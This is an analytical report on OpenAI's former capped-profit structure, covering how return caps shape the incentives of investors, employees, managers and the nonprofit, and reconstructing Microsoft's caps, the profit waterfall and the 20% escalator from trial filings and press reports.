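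Weiss adds that a company with unusual terms may lose an investor's attention before anyone calculates how the cap would affect returns. Venture investors meet dozens of companies for each one they back, and they expect familiar documents. In 2022, 85% of the charters that start-ups filed followed a single industry template.

Weiss accepts that famous founders can overcome this difficulty in raising money. He cites Anthropic, whose first two large rounds raised $124 million and $580 million when the medians for such rounds were $11 million and $23 million. But those rounds came before Anthropic set up its trust, and it never capped returns, so they show how much investors wanted to back the team but are little evidence of their tolerance for caps. With so few capped companies to study, the discount that investors demand remains unknown.

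### Whether 100x was too high or too low

Many early critics thought OpenAI's cap was too generous. TechCrunch called it "rather high" and compared the offer to good terms on Martian real estate. Weiss notes that others thought the limits were too high for investors and staff to care about.

The opposite objection is that a 100x cap cuts into the outcomes that justify backing an untested company, since some of the best venture deals have returned several hundred times the money invested. OpenAI's growth gives this objection some support. If its first investors bought in at a valuation of $3 billion or less, the $300 billion valuation that OpenAI reached in 2025 was at least a hundred times higher. Dilution would have made their gain somewhat smaller, and a valuation is not a payout, but reaching the cap had become a realistic possibility.

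Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, reports that reactions to OpenAI's new structure ranged from acceptance to outrage. OpenAI defended the structure by citing the enormous profits it expected from artificial general intelligence.

On that assumption, the exact multiple hardly matters to the charity. Suppose a company pays its owners $10 trillion over its life, and an investor holds an undiluted 10% stake that cost $10 million. With a 100x cap, the investor receives $1 billion of the stake's $1 trillion. With a 1,000x cap, they receive $10 billion, and the charity still gets 99% of the stake's payout. But if the company pays out only $50 billion, the charity gets $4 billion from the stake with a 100x cap and nothing with a 1,000x cap. A founder who expects profits on the scale of the first case can offer investors a very high cap and expect the charity to lose little, but the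 charity loses much more of its share if the company is only one of the best venture investments of its time.

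## How a cap changes what investors, staff and managers want

OpenAI capped returns because it wanted most of the value it created to go to the public, and because it expected the cap to change how people behaved while they built the technology. On a page about its structure that Weiss quotes, the company wrote that investors and employees with capped returns would develop AI in a way that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability" instead of simply maximising profit. Not For Private Gain, a series of open letters opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, counted the caps among the governance safeguards that the company would lose.

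As Weiss reconstructs the argument, most people will give up some money to protect others, but only up to a point. An investor might block a dangerous product at a personal cost of $1 million but not at a cost of $1 billion. A cap reduces the sum at stake, so restraint costs the investor less. Weiss argues that this works only if the cap affects what holders expect to earn and doesn't create a new bad incentive, and he doubts that capped companies can count on either condition.

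### Below, near and above the cap

Weiss tests the idea on an imaginary start-up, Alpha, with an expected sale price of $100 million. Two shareholders each own half, but only one has a return cap, with any excess going to a nonprofit. The managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public. It is equally likely to raise the sale price to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. On average it adds $5 million to the company's value, but either shareholder can veto it.

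The uncapped shareholder would receive $60 million or $45 million instead of $50 million, an average gain of $2.5 million, and would support the feature without caring about safety at all. The capped shareholder's interest depends on the cap:

| Return cap | Payout without the feature | Payout if the feature fails to pay for itself | Payout if it succeeds | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
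| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

With a cap of $500 million, the shareholder is so far below the limit that they behave like an ordinary shareholder. They support this feature, but they would also support a profitable product that harmed the public. With a cap of $50 million, they bear half of any loss and get none of the gain, so they will agree to the feature only if they care enough about safety to give up an expected $2.5 million. With a cap of $5 million, they receive the same amount whatever happens, so even a slight concern for the public is enough to win their vote.

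Real investors don't know in advance whether they will reach their caps. If a decision adds one dollar to the company's total payout in every possible outcome, a holder with a share *s*, who paid *I* and has a cap multiple of *k*, gains on average:

*s* × P(*sV* < *kI*)

This is the holder's share multiplied by the probability that the cap is not reached. An investor with a 10% stake and a one-in-four chance of reaching the cap gains 7.5 cents instead of 10. If the chance is one in a hundred, as in the earlier illustration of a 100x cap, the investor gains 9.9 cents, and the cap barely affects their view of everyday business decisions.

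The same cap has a much larger effect on decisions aimed at an extraordinary success. In that illustration, the best outcome paid the uncapped investor $5 billion and the capped one $1 billion. A gamble that raised the chance of that outcome by one percentage point, and lowered the chance of total failure by the same amount, would be worth $50 million to the uncapped investor and $10 million to the capped one. OpenAI's argument is strongest here, because it worried most about decisions that could bring enormous profits.

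Investors in the same company can also want different things. In the earlier waterfall example where investors shared payouts with the charity from the start, the earliest, middle and newest investors reached their caps at total payouts of $15.6 billion, $125 billion and $500 billion. If everyone expects payouts of about $125 billion, the earliest investor gains nothing from further growth, the middle one mainly fears a setback, and the newest wants growth as much as any ordinary shareholder. The newest may also have the most influence. Weiss observes that OpenAI's investors gained bargaining power as it needed more capital, so a company that keeps raising money will keep giving influence to investors who are far from their caps.

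The evidence on whether the caps mattered to OpenAI's own holders is indirect. Weiss points out that if investors pressed to have the caps removed, as the press reported, they must have thought the caps were low enough to matter. A May 2025 letter from Altman, quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, gives a different impression. He wrote that the capped-profit structure had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a field of many strong companies. If competition had made extreme profits less likely, fewer holders would have reached their caps, and the caps would have restrained them less.

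### Which risks a capped investor refuses

Weiss concludes that a cap can turn investors against useful safety work. But an investor near the cap dislikes any uncertain bet, and releasing a dangerous product is usually one too. Weiss accepts that a cap improves an investor's incentives when profit and the public interest conflict, though his example covers only a safety feature.

Suppose Alpha's managers instead want to release a product without proper testing. The company would then have an even chance of selling for $160 million or, after an accident, $50 million. The average gain is again $5 million, but the spread of outcomes is much wider.

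| Shareholder with half of Alpha | Average change from the safety feature | Average change from the reckless launch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped, or capped at $500 million | +$2.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| Capped at $50 million | −$2.5 million | −$12.5 million |
| Capped at $5 million | 0 | 0 |

The uncapped shareholder has the same financial reason to approve the safety feature as the launch. The shareholder capped at $50 million has a financial reason to veto both, but would lose five times as much from the launch as from the safety feature. Moderate concern for the public could persuade this shareholder to accept the safety feature, but would strengthen their opposition to the launch.

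Safety measures often work like insurance, so a cap that makes investors more cautious can lead them to support such measures even if they care only about money. Suppose Alpha has a 90% chance of selling for $110 million and a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves it worth $10 million. Thorough testing would cost $12 million and remove the risk, so Alpha would certainly sell for $98 million. An uncapped shareholder who owns half of Alpha would lose $1 million on average from the testing and vote against it. A shareholder with the same stake but a $50 million cap would gain $3.5 million on average, because their payout in the good case would fall only from $50 million to $49 million and they would no longer face a 10% chance of receiving just $5 million.

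Weiss's objection therefore depends on the kind of safety work. Investors near their caps will favour measures that make the company's financial results more certain and resist those that make them less certain. A cap also reduces the profit investors give up by acting responsibly, but it doesn't make them bear harms that the company never has to pay for. If an accident injures the public but leaves the sale price unchanged, even a cautious investor has no financial reason to prevent it.

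### Investors who profit in other ways

Weiss argues that caps are a poor way to influence strategic investors, because these investors also get benefits outside their stakes. For example, a company that invested to get early access to a technology may press for faster development regardless of its cap.

Suppose a cloud company that invested in a developer has reached its return cap. If a new product leads the developer to buy another $5 billion of computing a year from the cloud company, which keeps 30% of that as profit, the cloud company earns $1.5 billion a year from the launch. The cap has removed its motive to profit from the stake, but the larger motive to profit from selling computing remains. Microsoft, for example, held licences to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue alongside its capped stake.

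Large companies can even get a start-up's staff and technology without buying the company. Weiss describes deals from 2024 in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired employees of the AI start-ups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection and paid to license the start-ups' technology. The licence fees went towards repaying their investors. If a capped-profit company made such a deal, its charity might eventually receive part of the fee, but would get nothing for the employees who left.

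Weiss argues that corporate investors put strategy first, citing a survey in which only 11% of corporate venture units ranked financial aims above strategic ones. He gives the sample as 79 units, but *Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev and Wang, 2021), which presents the survey, reports interviews with 74 units, or 78% of those active at S&P 500 companies. *Corporate Venture Capital* (Strebulaev, 2022) uses data from the same 74 units and lists developing new businesses as a main objective for 50%, supporting existing businesses for 37% and financial returns for 25%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some units evidently named more than one objective.

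Some corporate venture units almost ignore returns. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Peek Inside the Hidden, Messy World of Corporate Venture Capital* (2022) quotes an interviewee whose chief financial officer did not want returns tracked and planned to write off every investment as research spending. Only 15% of the interviewees received a share of investment profits, the usual reward at an independent venture firm. A cap on their employer's return would have had little effect on the pay of most of the others.

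More recent evidence is less favourable to Weiss. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital* classified 59 of the world's most active corporate venture units as of January 2025. It found that 36% leaned towards financial returns, 34% leaned towards strategic benefits and 30% tried to give them equal weight. The researchers based these labels on each unit's stated aims and investments, and their sample included funds owned by Asian financial firms, so the results don't contradict the earlier survey. But they suggest that a cap would matter to many corporate investors. The objection is strongest for an investor that also sells the company something essential, such as computing power.

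### Why capped holders want early payment

Holders who have nothing to gain from higher profits may still care a great deal about when they are paid. An investor who expects to earn 10% a year elsewhere values $1 billion due in a year at $909 million today. Suppose the company wants to postpone a launch for a year to do more testing, and the delay would raise all its later payouts by 15%. An ordinary shareholder's stake would be worth about 4.5% more today, even after accounting for the wait. The stake of an investor who will reach a fixed cap either way would be worth about 9% less, because that investor gets none of the increase.

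A fixed multiple therefore rewards speed. When profits are far above the cap, investors lose nothing if the company gives up some profit for safety, but they do lose if it takes longer to pay them. This gives them a reason to oppose long testing periods and to prefer payouts now over reinvestment in research. OpenAI's investors had no right to demand payment, so they could act on this preference only by persuading the company or refusing to put in more money.

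A cap that rises each year weakens investors' pressure for early payment. At the 20% annual increase reported for OpenAI, a $1 billion cap becomes $1.2 billion after a year. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere values that at $1.09 billion today, so they gain about 9% by waiting, provided the company can still pay the larger sum. If the cap rose by 10% a year instead, they would have no reason to prefer one date over the other.

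In exchange for this patience, the charity waits longer for its surplus. A high escalator also restores some of the investor's interest in profit, which the cap was meant to remove. Under a $1 billion cap, an investor whose share of payouts would come to $2 billion gains nothing from further growth. If the cap rises 20% a year, it reaches $2.07 billion after four years, and the investor again benefits from each extra dollar.

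### Staff and their profit units

OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares or options. Sherwood News compared them to profits interests, a form of pay that gives employees a share of a company's profits. The cap on these units is much less clear than the one on first-round investments. OpenAI's 2019 announcement gave no figure for staff, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects public evidence on the caps, does not settle how employee equity works. One account of a job offer describes a limit of ten times the units' value when granted, so a $2 million grant could pay at most $20 million. According to the National Law Review, the units had a built-in profit cap until the October 2025 restructuring removed it.

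If that 10x limit applied generally, employees would have reached it at very different times. Leaving dilution aside, units granted when OpenAI was worth $27 billion would have reached their cap at a valuation of $270 billion, and units granted at $86 billion would have reached it at $860 billion. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, an employee with only the earlier units would have had nothing more to gain from growth, while a colleague with the later ones could still have gained up to 72%.

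OpenAI employees could sell their units in tender offers before the company made a profit, at a price based on what it might earn in future. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, reported one in 2023 at a valuation of about $27 billion. Palazzolo and Victor, in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*, described a later sale open to former employees. That sale was pending in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to resign after the board dismissed Altman.

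The amounts that OpenAI employees could sell soon grew. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell stakes to the Japanese investor SoftBank for up to $1.6 billion in total (Fortune, 2024). Each could sell up to $10 million, and only stakes issued more than two years earlier qualified. A tender in October 2025 came to $6.6 billion. According to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), more than 600 people reportedly took part, and about 75 reached the limit of $30 million each. Those 75 would have received about a third of the money.

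These sales bring employees' incentives closer to those of ordinary shareholders. An employee who plans to sell next year gains from whatever raises the valuation by then, such as fast growth or an impressive product, even if the profits never follow. The cap affects them only by holding down the resale price, so a cap far above the current valuation doesn't make them more patient.

Because the company's managers controlled these sales, employees with valuable units also had a reason to stay on good terms with them. Exit terms could add another reason. One OpenAI exit agreement let departing employees keep their vested units if they settled all claims against the company. With a lower cap, employees would have had less to lose in a dispute.

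A cap can also drive away potential recruits. Weiss expects them either to prefer uncapped shares elsewhere or to ask for higher salaries, which would leave less money for research. An employee may still lose less from a cap than a venture fund would, because an employee can't spread their working life over dozens of companies and so places less value on a small chance of great wealth.

Suppose an employee has $1 million in savings and a grant with a 1% chance of paying $200 million and a 99% chance of paying nothing. A cap of $20 million removes 90% of the grant's expected value. But if the employee gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of their wealth, a common assumption in economics, the cap reduces the grant's worth to them from about $54,000 to about $31,000, a drop of only about 43%.

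OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that becoming a public benefit corporation would let it "better compete for capital and top talent", though it was then defending the change against a lawsuit by Musk. Competition for staff continued after OpenAI removed the caps. In December 2025, Walker (2025) reported that new staff no longer had to work for a year before earning their first shares, a change he attributed to rivalry with other AI laboratories. Two months later, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's stock pay at an average of $1.5 million per employee and about 46% of its revenue. Some of the pressure on pay evidently came from rivals' offers and would have existed without a cap.

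### Founders and managers

A large stake gives a founder a reason to work hard and not waste the company's money. Weiss argues that a cap can severely weaken this incentive. Once the stake reaches its cap, the founder makes no more money from it, however well the company does.

Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI shows how large a founder's uncapped stake can become. Brockman, the company's president, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had put none of his own money into the company (Newsday, 2026). That is about 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Because he invested nothing, a cap set as a multiple of his investment would have been zero, so a cap on his stake would have needed a different basis.

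Managers can also have financial interests that a cap on their stake would not limit. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he had an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman had interests, including the fusion energy firm Helion and the discussion site Reddit. Even on fair terms, such deals can make a manager richer as the company grows. Holdings can also tie one manager's fortune to another's. Brockman disclosed holdings in two start-ups backed by Altman and in Altman's family fund, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*.

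Managers who gain nothing from further payouts may prefer to keep the money inside the company. Glaeser and Shleifer's nonprofit founder spent the surplus on better offices and longer holidays. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a larger research budget or more computing power, both of which bring prestige. Because the 2023 agreement let OpenAI reinvest all its cash flow, managers could have expanded the business for years without paying the charity anything. Spending the money on safety research could have served the mission, but the expansion could equally have sped up the race to build more powerful systems.

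### The charity's stake in very large outcomes

In 2019, OpenAI tried to keep its directors from sharing the investors' motives. Only a minority of the charity's board could hold financial stakes in the business at one time, and members with stakes could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The charity itself still had a financial interest, because it would receive all returns above the caps.

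In the Alpha example, the nonprofit receives whatever the capped shareholder's half earns above $50 million, so it gets nothing at a sale price of $100 million. The safety feature gives it an even chance of $10 million, worth $5 million on average, while the reckless launch gives it an even chance of $30 million, worth $15 million. Under the cap, the launch would cost the investor $12.5 million on average, but the nonprofit would gain more than that. The cap therefore shifts the incentive to take risks from the investor to the nonprofit, which was also in control in OpenAI's design.

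The charity has the strongest incentive to take risks when the company is near the investors' caps, because it then has little to lose and a lot to gain. It has no financial reason to favour growth when the company is far below the caps, unless it also shares in earlier payouts. Once the company is far above the caps, the charity gains and loses with the company's value, as an ordinary shareholder does. For example, if the capped shareholder's limit were $5 million, the charity would gain an average of $2.5 million from either proposal and would have no preference for the dangerous one.

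The main reason to expect charity directors to behave differently from investors is that they cannot keep the surplus for themselves. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another developer that shared its values, even if its investors received nothing. But a conscientious director who believes the charity would spend its money very well could still be tempted to gamble, because they may count a possible fortune as a benefit to humanity and weigh it against the risk of an accident. The temptation is greater when expected profits are enormous, and the prospect of such profits was OpenAI's reason for having a cap.

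By late 2024, OpenAI was arguing for a new structure, objecting that the existing one did not allow the board to "directly consider the interests of those who would finance ...". A supporter of the 2019 design could reply that it was meant to prevent the board from doing so.

Since OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization, its charity has held 26% of the business as ordinary shares. OpenAI had presented this as an advantage, because the charity's resources would grow with the company. The charity now gains 26 cents from each extra dollar of value, even in a moderate success that might have paid it nothing under the caps. It therefore has less reason to gamble on an extreme result and a more consistent reason to favour growth.

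The charity also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI valued the charity's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. If the number of shares stays the same, the company would have to be worth more than roughly $5 trillion for the charity to receive the extra shares. As the company approached that value, the charity would again have a financial reason to prefer a risky plan to a safe one.

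## OpenAI's caps from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, OpenAI announced only one cap multiple, the 100x it offered its first-round investors. Most of the other terms came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft. The court dismissed the suit in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Some of the figures come from Microsoft's own emails and memos. Others come from Musk's lawyers or an expert who testified for him, and Musk's side wanted to show that investors had gained at the charity's expense. GeekWire cautioned that even the internal documents were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

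### A pitch of $500 billion in total

In November 2018, Altman told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about the planned structure over dinner. Scott reported to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that it offered investment returns "capped at $500B", according to a filing by Musk's lawyers quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. According to the filing, Altman claimed that if OpenAI ever reached $500 billion in returns, "the balance over that goes directly to the 501(c)3", meaning the charity.

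The filing gives $500 billion as the limit on OpenAI's returns as a whole, and puts Microsoft's own limit at 20 times its investment, or $20 billion. Heath's heading for the passage contradicts this by applying the $500 billion to Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion, which would make the cap 500 times the investment.

According to GeekWire, Scott testified that he also learned at the dinner that OpenAI was raising $500 million. With a 100x cap, investors in that round could have received at most $50 billion. The other $450 billion was presumably for later investors and staff, unless Altman was only giving a rough idea of the scale.

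The structure OpenAI announced in March 2019 had a separate cap for each investor and no published total. With a fixed total, the charity would have known in advance when its surplus would begin.

### Falling multiples and rising caps

The 100x cap covered little of the money that OpenAI eventually raised. According to a Wall Street Journal breakdown quoted in Money Stuff's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), the earliest investors would receive the first $194 million. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents from Microsoft's third investment, reported that the first payment would return those investors' principal. GeekWire's account of the 2019 deal implies a similar amount. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the limited partners' contributions, which leaves about $176 million from everyone else. If the whole $194 million carried a 100x cap, its holders could receive up to $19.4 billion, almost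 as much as Microsoft could receive on an investment five times as large.

Microsoft invested three times before OpenAI began planning to end the capped structure. The multiples below come from the filing by Musk's lawyers.

| Agreement | Investment | Cap multiple | Return cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | 20x | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | 6x | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | 6x | $60 billion |
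| **Total** | **$13 billion** | **7.1x on average** | **$92 billion** |

Microsoft's board initially approved a $2 billion investment in 2019, but the company invested only half. According to the filing, Microsoft hoped that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". OpenAI also left the 20x cap out of its public announcement at Microsoft's request, according to the filing. Outsiders therefore debated the 100x cap for years, although a much lower cap applied to most of the money.

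The 2021 investment stayed secret until January 2023, but Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits, which fits the 6x in the filing. OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that later investors would get lower multiples, and the multiple fell from 100x to 20x and then to 6x. It did not fall again in 2023, although OpenAI had just released ChatGPT and the investment was five times larger.

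A memo that Microsoft's board received in January 2023 is the best check on the lawyers' multiples. It gave Microsoft a target redemption amount of $92 billion, the total that the company was to receive before its claim on OpenAI's profits ended. The three caps in the filing also add up to $92 billion. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* names Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as the memo's author and calls the figure a projected return, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a goal. Because it is a sum of caps, the figure was the most that Microsoft could receive under the initial terms and doesn't show how much the company expected to earn.

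Microsoft's cap is better read as $92 billion in total, because a target redemption amount limits everything the holder receives. Fortune (2023) added the $13 billion of principal to that figure and concluded that Microsoft would share in OpenAI's profits until it had received $105 billion. That would be right if the multiples of 20, 6 and 6 measured profit alone.

### "Not terribly constraining"

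Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, emailed Nadella, Scott and other executives about the cap on 14 July 2019, shortly before the companies announced the first investment. "Given the cap is actually larger than 90% of public companies", she wrote, she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She seems to have been comparing the $20 billion limit with those companies' stock market values. According to GeekWire, she also noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from sales of Azure, its cloud service, than from any capped return.

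Hood's email is better evidence of what an investor thought than anything the companies wrote for the public, because she was advising colleagues on whether to spend $1 billion. It supports Weiss's doubt that caps influence investors, since Hood treated OpenAI's cap as a minor term in the deal.

But her judgement was about OpenAI's prospects in 2019, when it had about a hundred employees and no commercial products. By October 2025 buyers valued it at $500 billion, and the chance that Microsoft would reach its limit was no longer remote.

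### Who would receive OpenAI's profits

The 2023 agreements set the order in which profits would go to the different holders. Fortune described part of this waterfall in January 2023, and the Wall Street Journal published a fuller version in 2024:

1. The earliest investors receive the first $194 million.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of the next $17.3 billion, which is just enough to return its $13 billion. Early investors and employees share the other 25%.
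3. After that, Microsoft takes 49%, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%.
4. Once the holders have reached their limits, the nonprofit takes everything.

The filing by Musk's lawyers gives the same shares of 49% for Microsoft and 2% for the nonprofit.

The Journal's version did not include Microsoft's limit. Money Stuff used $137.5 billion as an example, ten times the $13.75 billion that Microsoft had invested by then, and calculated that Microsoft would stop collecting once profits reached $272 billion. With the actual limit of $92 billion, Microsoft's claim would have ended at total profits of about $179 billion. It would have received $13 billion at the second stage and needed another $79 billion, which at 49 cents in the dollar required about $161 billion of further profits.

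The table shows how different levels of total profit would have been divided. It leaves out later increases in the caps and uses the higher of the two published totals for the holders' claims, $275 billion.

| Total profits distributed | Microsoft | Employees and other investors | The nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 0 |
| $100 billion | $53.4 billion | $45 billion | $1.7 billion |
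| $179 billion | $92 billion | $84 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $275 billion | $92 billion | $177 billion | $6.1 billion |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $177 billion | $231 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $177 billion | $731 billion |

If the company had made $100 billion in profits, an extraordinary success by ordinary standards, the charity that controlled it would have received less than 2% of them. These terms are close to the version of a waterfall in which investors are paid before the charity. The charity's share looks generous only in the bottom rows of the table, and OpenAI was far from earning those profits in January 2023. It was then projecting a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, and Fortune pointed out that even Apple earned only about $100 billion a year.

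### The nonprofit's own capped claim

Besides its claim to the surplus profits, the nonprofit held a capped stake of its own, which entitled it to the 2% at the third stage. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this stake when he testified for Musk (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The agreement treated the intellectual property that the nonprofit had contributed as an investment of $60.8 million, with a target redemption amount of $6.08 billion.

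That is a multiple of exactly 100, the same as the first-round investors received. The nonprofit's claim was smaller than it might have been because the multiple applied to $60.8 million, less than half of the $137 million in cash that OpenAI says donors gave it. If the agreement had credited the nonprofit with all $137 million, the same multiple would have produced a claim of $13.7 billion. However, much of the money had already been spent on salaries and computing, and a company's research can be worth more or less than it cost.

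### How much came ahead of the surplus

In their filing, Musk's lawyers put the total owed to outside investors before the surplus began at $261 billion. Schizer, who testified for Musk's side, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to repay everyone.

The lower figure can be reconstructed from other sources. Microsoft's limit was $92 billion. Fortune reported in 2023 that venture investors buying employees' shares could receive up to $150 billion. The earliest investors had put in $194 million, and their limit of 100 times that amount was $19.4 billion. Together, these limits total $261.4 billion. If that total is complete, the $150 billion probably covers all the employees' shares, not only those that venture investors bought, because neither of the other two amounts includes employees.

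The gap of about $14 billion between the two totals is harder to explain. The lower figure may leave out the nonprofit's $6.08 billion because the nonprofit is not an outside investor. Including it brings the total to about $267.5 billion, which still leaves $7.5 billion unexplained. Schizer's total may instead count the return of principal separately. Adding Microsoft's $13 billion and the earliest investors' $194 million to $261.4 billion gives $274.6 billion, very close to his figure. But this would count Microsoft's claim the way Fortune did, and it would exclude the nonprofit's $6.08 billion unless the $19.4 billion already includes it. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

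The uncertainty matters little to the charity's position. Either total is about half of the $500 billion Altman mentioned in 2018, and the caps were due to rise by much more than $14 billion a year.

### The 20% escalator

The Information reported in January 2023 that OpenAI would replace its fixed caps with limits that could rise by 20% a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023). The memo to Microsoft's board confirmed this change to Microsoft's cap. According to Luciano-Adams, the $92 billion would increase with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025, until Microsoft had received the full amount.

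At 20% a year, leaving inflation aside, the time *n* that a cap takes to double is:

1.2^*n* = 2, so *n* = ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years

Microsoft's limit would therefore have passed $184 billion before the end of the fourth year. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, made the same point to the jury.

The sources disagree about what the 20% applied to. In Luciano-Adams's account of the memo, it applied to the whole $92 billion. The filing by Musk's lawyers mentions it only in connection with the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment. The difference grows over time:

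| Annual increases | Microsoft's limit if all $92 billion rises | Limit if only the $60 billion rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 billion | $104 billion |
| 4 | $191 billion | $156 billion |
| 10 | $570 billion | $404 billion |

On the narrower reading, Microsoft's limit would take a little over five years to double. The memo is better evidence of how Microsoft understood the deal than an opponent's summary, but only the contract could settle which reading is correct.

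The escalator undid much of the reduction in the cap multiple. The 2023 investment started at 6x, far below the 20x of 2019, but its multiple would have reached 21.5x after seven annual increases. OpenAI could accurately say publicly that newer investors had accepted lower multiples, even though an investor who waited long enough could end up with a higher one.

If every holder's limit rose in the same way, the $275 billion payable before the charity received any surplus would have grown by $55 billion in the first year and passed Altman's original $500 billion with the fourth increase. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so no payments would have reduced the total in the meantime. The charity would have come closer to its surplus only if OpenAI's expected lifetime profits grew faster than the limits. Judging by its valuation, which rose from about $27 billion in a 2023 share sale to $500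 billion in October 2025, they did for a while. But no company can grow at that rate for long, and the limits would have kept rising until holders were paid in full.

The capped structure hardly had time to operate. OpenAI ended it in October 2025, when Microsoft exchanged its claim for 27% of the new company's stock, worth about $135 billion according to Fortune (2025).

New investors had apparently begun to invest without caps before then. Microsoft put another $750 million into OpenAI in the October 2024 funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion. Matt Levine wrote in Money Stuff that this money was "probably more like common equity" than like the earlier capped investments. In May 2025, he wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently" (Levine, 2025).

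### What Microsoft gained outside the cap

Hood had expected cloud sales to matter more than the capped return, and Microsoft structured each investment to make that possible. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider under the 2019 agreement and remained so in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft would provide much of the third investment as Azure computing, as it had with its earlier investments.

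A cap is also less strict than it appears when the investor pays in computing services. Suppose Microsoft supplied the whole $10 billion as cloud services and spent $7 billion providing them. The $60 billion cap would be six times the recorded investment but about 8.6 times what Microsoft had spent. A capped-profit company that accepts goods or services as an investment has to decide whether to credit them at the investor's selling price, which favours the investor, or at cost.

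Microsoft also received licences, which grew broader with each agreement. According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, the 2019 licence covered a single OpenAI model. The 2021 agreement let Microsoft commercialise any model OpenAI developed during the agreement's term and place up to ten of its own employees at OpenAI. Three months later, Microsoft released GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant and its first product built on OpenAI's technology. The 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to all intellectual property OpenAI had developed or would develop during the term, and doubled the number of embedded employees to 20. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that this meant one in ten engineers at OpenAI would work for Microsoft.

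Accounts differ on whether the 2023 licence covered artificial general intelligence. Luciano-Adams reported that Molo told the court it did, but the filing from his own side lists such systems as an exception. Later events support the filing. According to GeekWire, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped a clause in 2026 under which Microsoft might have lost access to later models once OpenAI announced it had reached artificial general intelligence. Such a clause would have served no purpose if Microsoft already had full rights. Still, the exception may have done Microsoft little harm. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argued that the clause favoured Microsoft, because its trigger depended on OpenAI's profits and OpenAI had never made any.

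The third benefit was a share of revenue, which the companies agreed to in 2021. According to Musk's lawyers, they settled on an 80–20 split in 2023. Thurrott described Microsoft as taking its 20% "off the top", which would be about $800 million of the roughly $4 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2024.

For an investor, a share of revenue has a large advantage over a capped share of profits. OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of every sale, even while losing money, so Microsoft didn't have to wait for profit distributions to begin. The payments also reduced any profits later available to the other holders and the nonprofit.

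Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership up to March 2025. The Information gave a broader figure, also cited by GeekWire, of more than $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, including Azure rentals, sales of Microsoft's Copilot products and the revenue share. Microsoft's capped stake, by contrast, depended on profits that OpenAI did not have. Both figures are revenue before costs. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including investments, infrastructure and hosting, at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026.

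Nadella also had motives beyond the financial return. The Next Web reported an internal email from April 2022 in which he worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM", a company that had let its supplier take over the most valuable part of its business.

Microsoft continued to benefit commercially from OpenAI after the caps ended. As part of the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft would need a profit margin of about 37% on those sales to earn $92 billion, its old limit. In April 2026, the companies renegotiated again. OpenAI gained the right to sell its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence, which runs to 2032, became non-exclusive.

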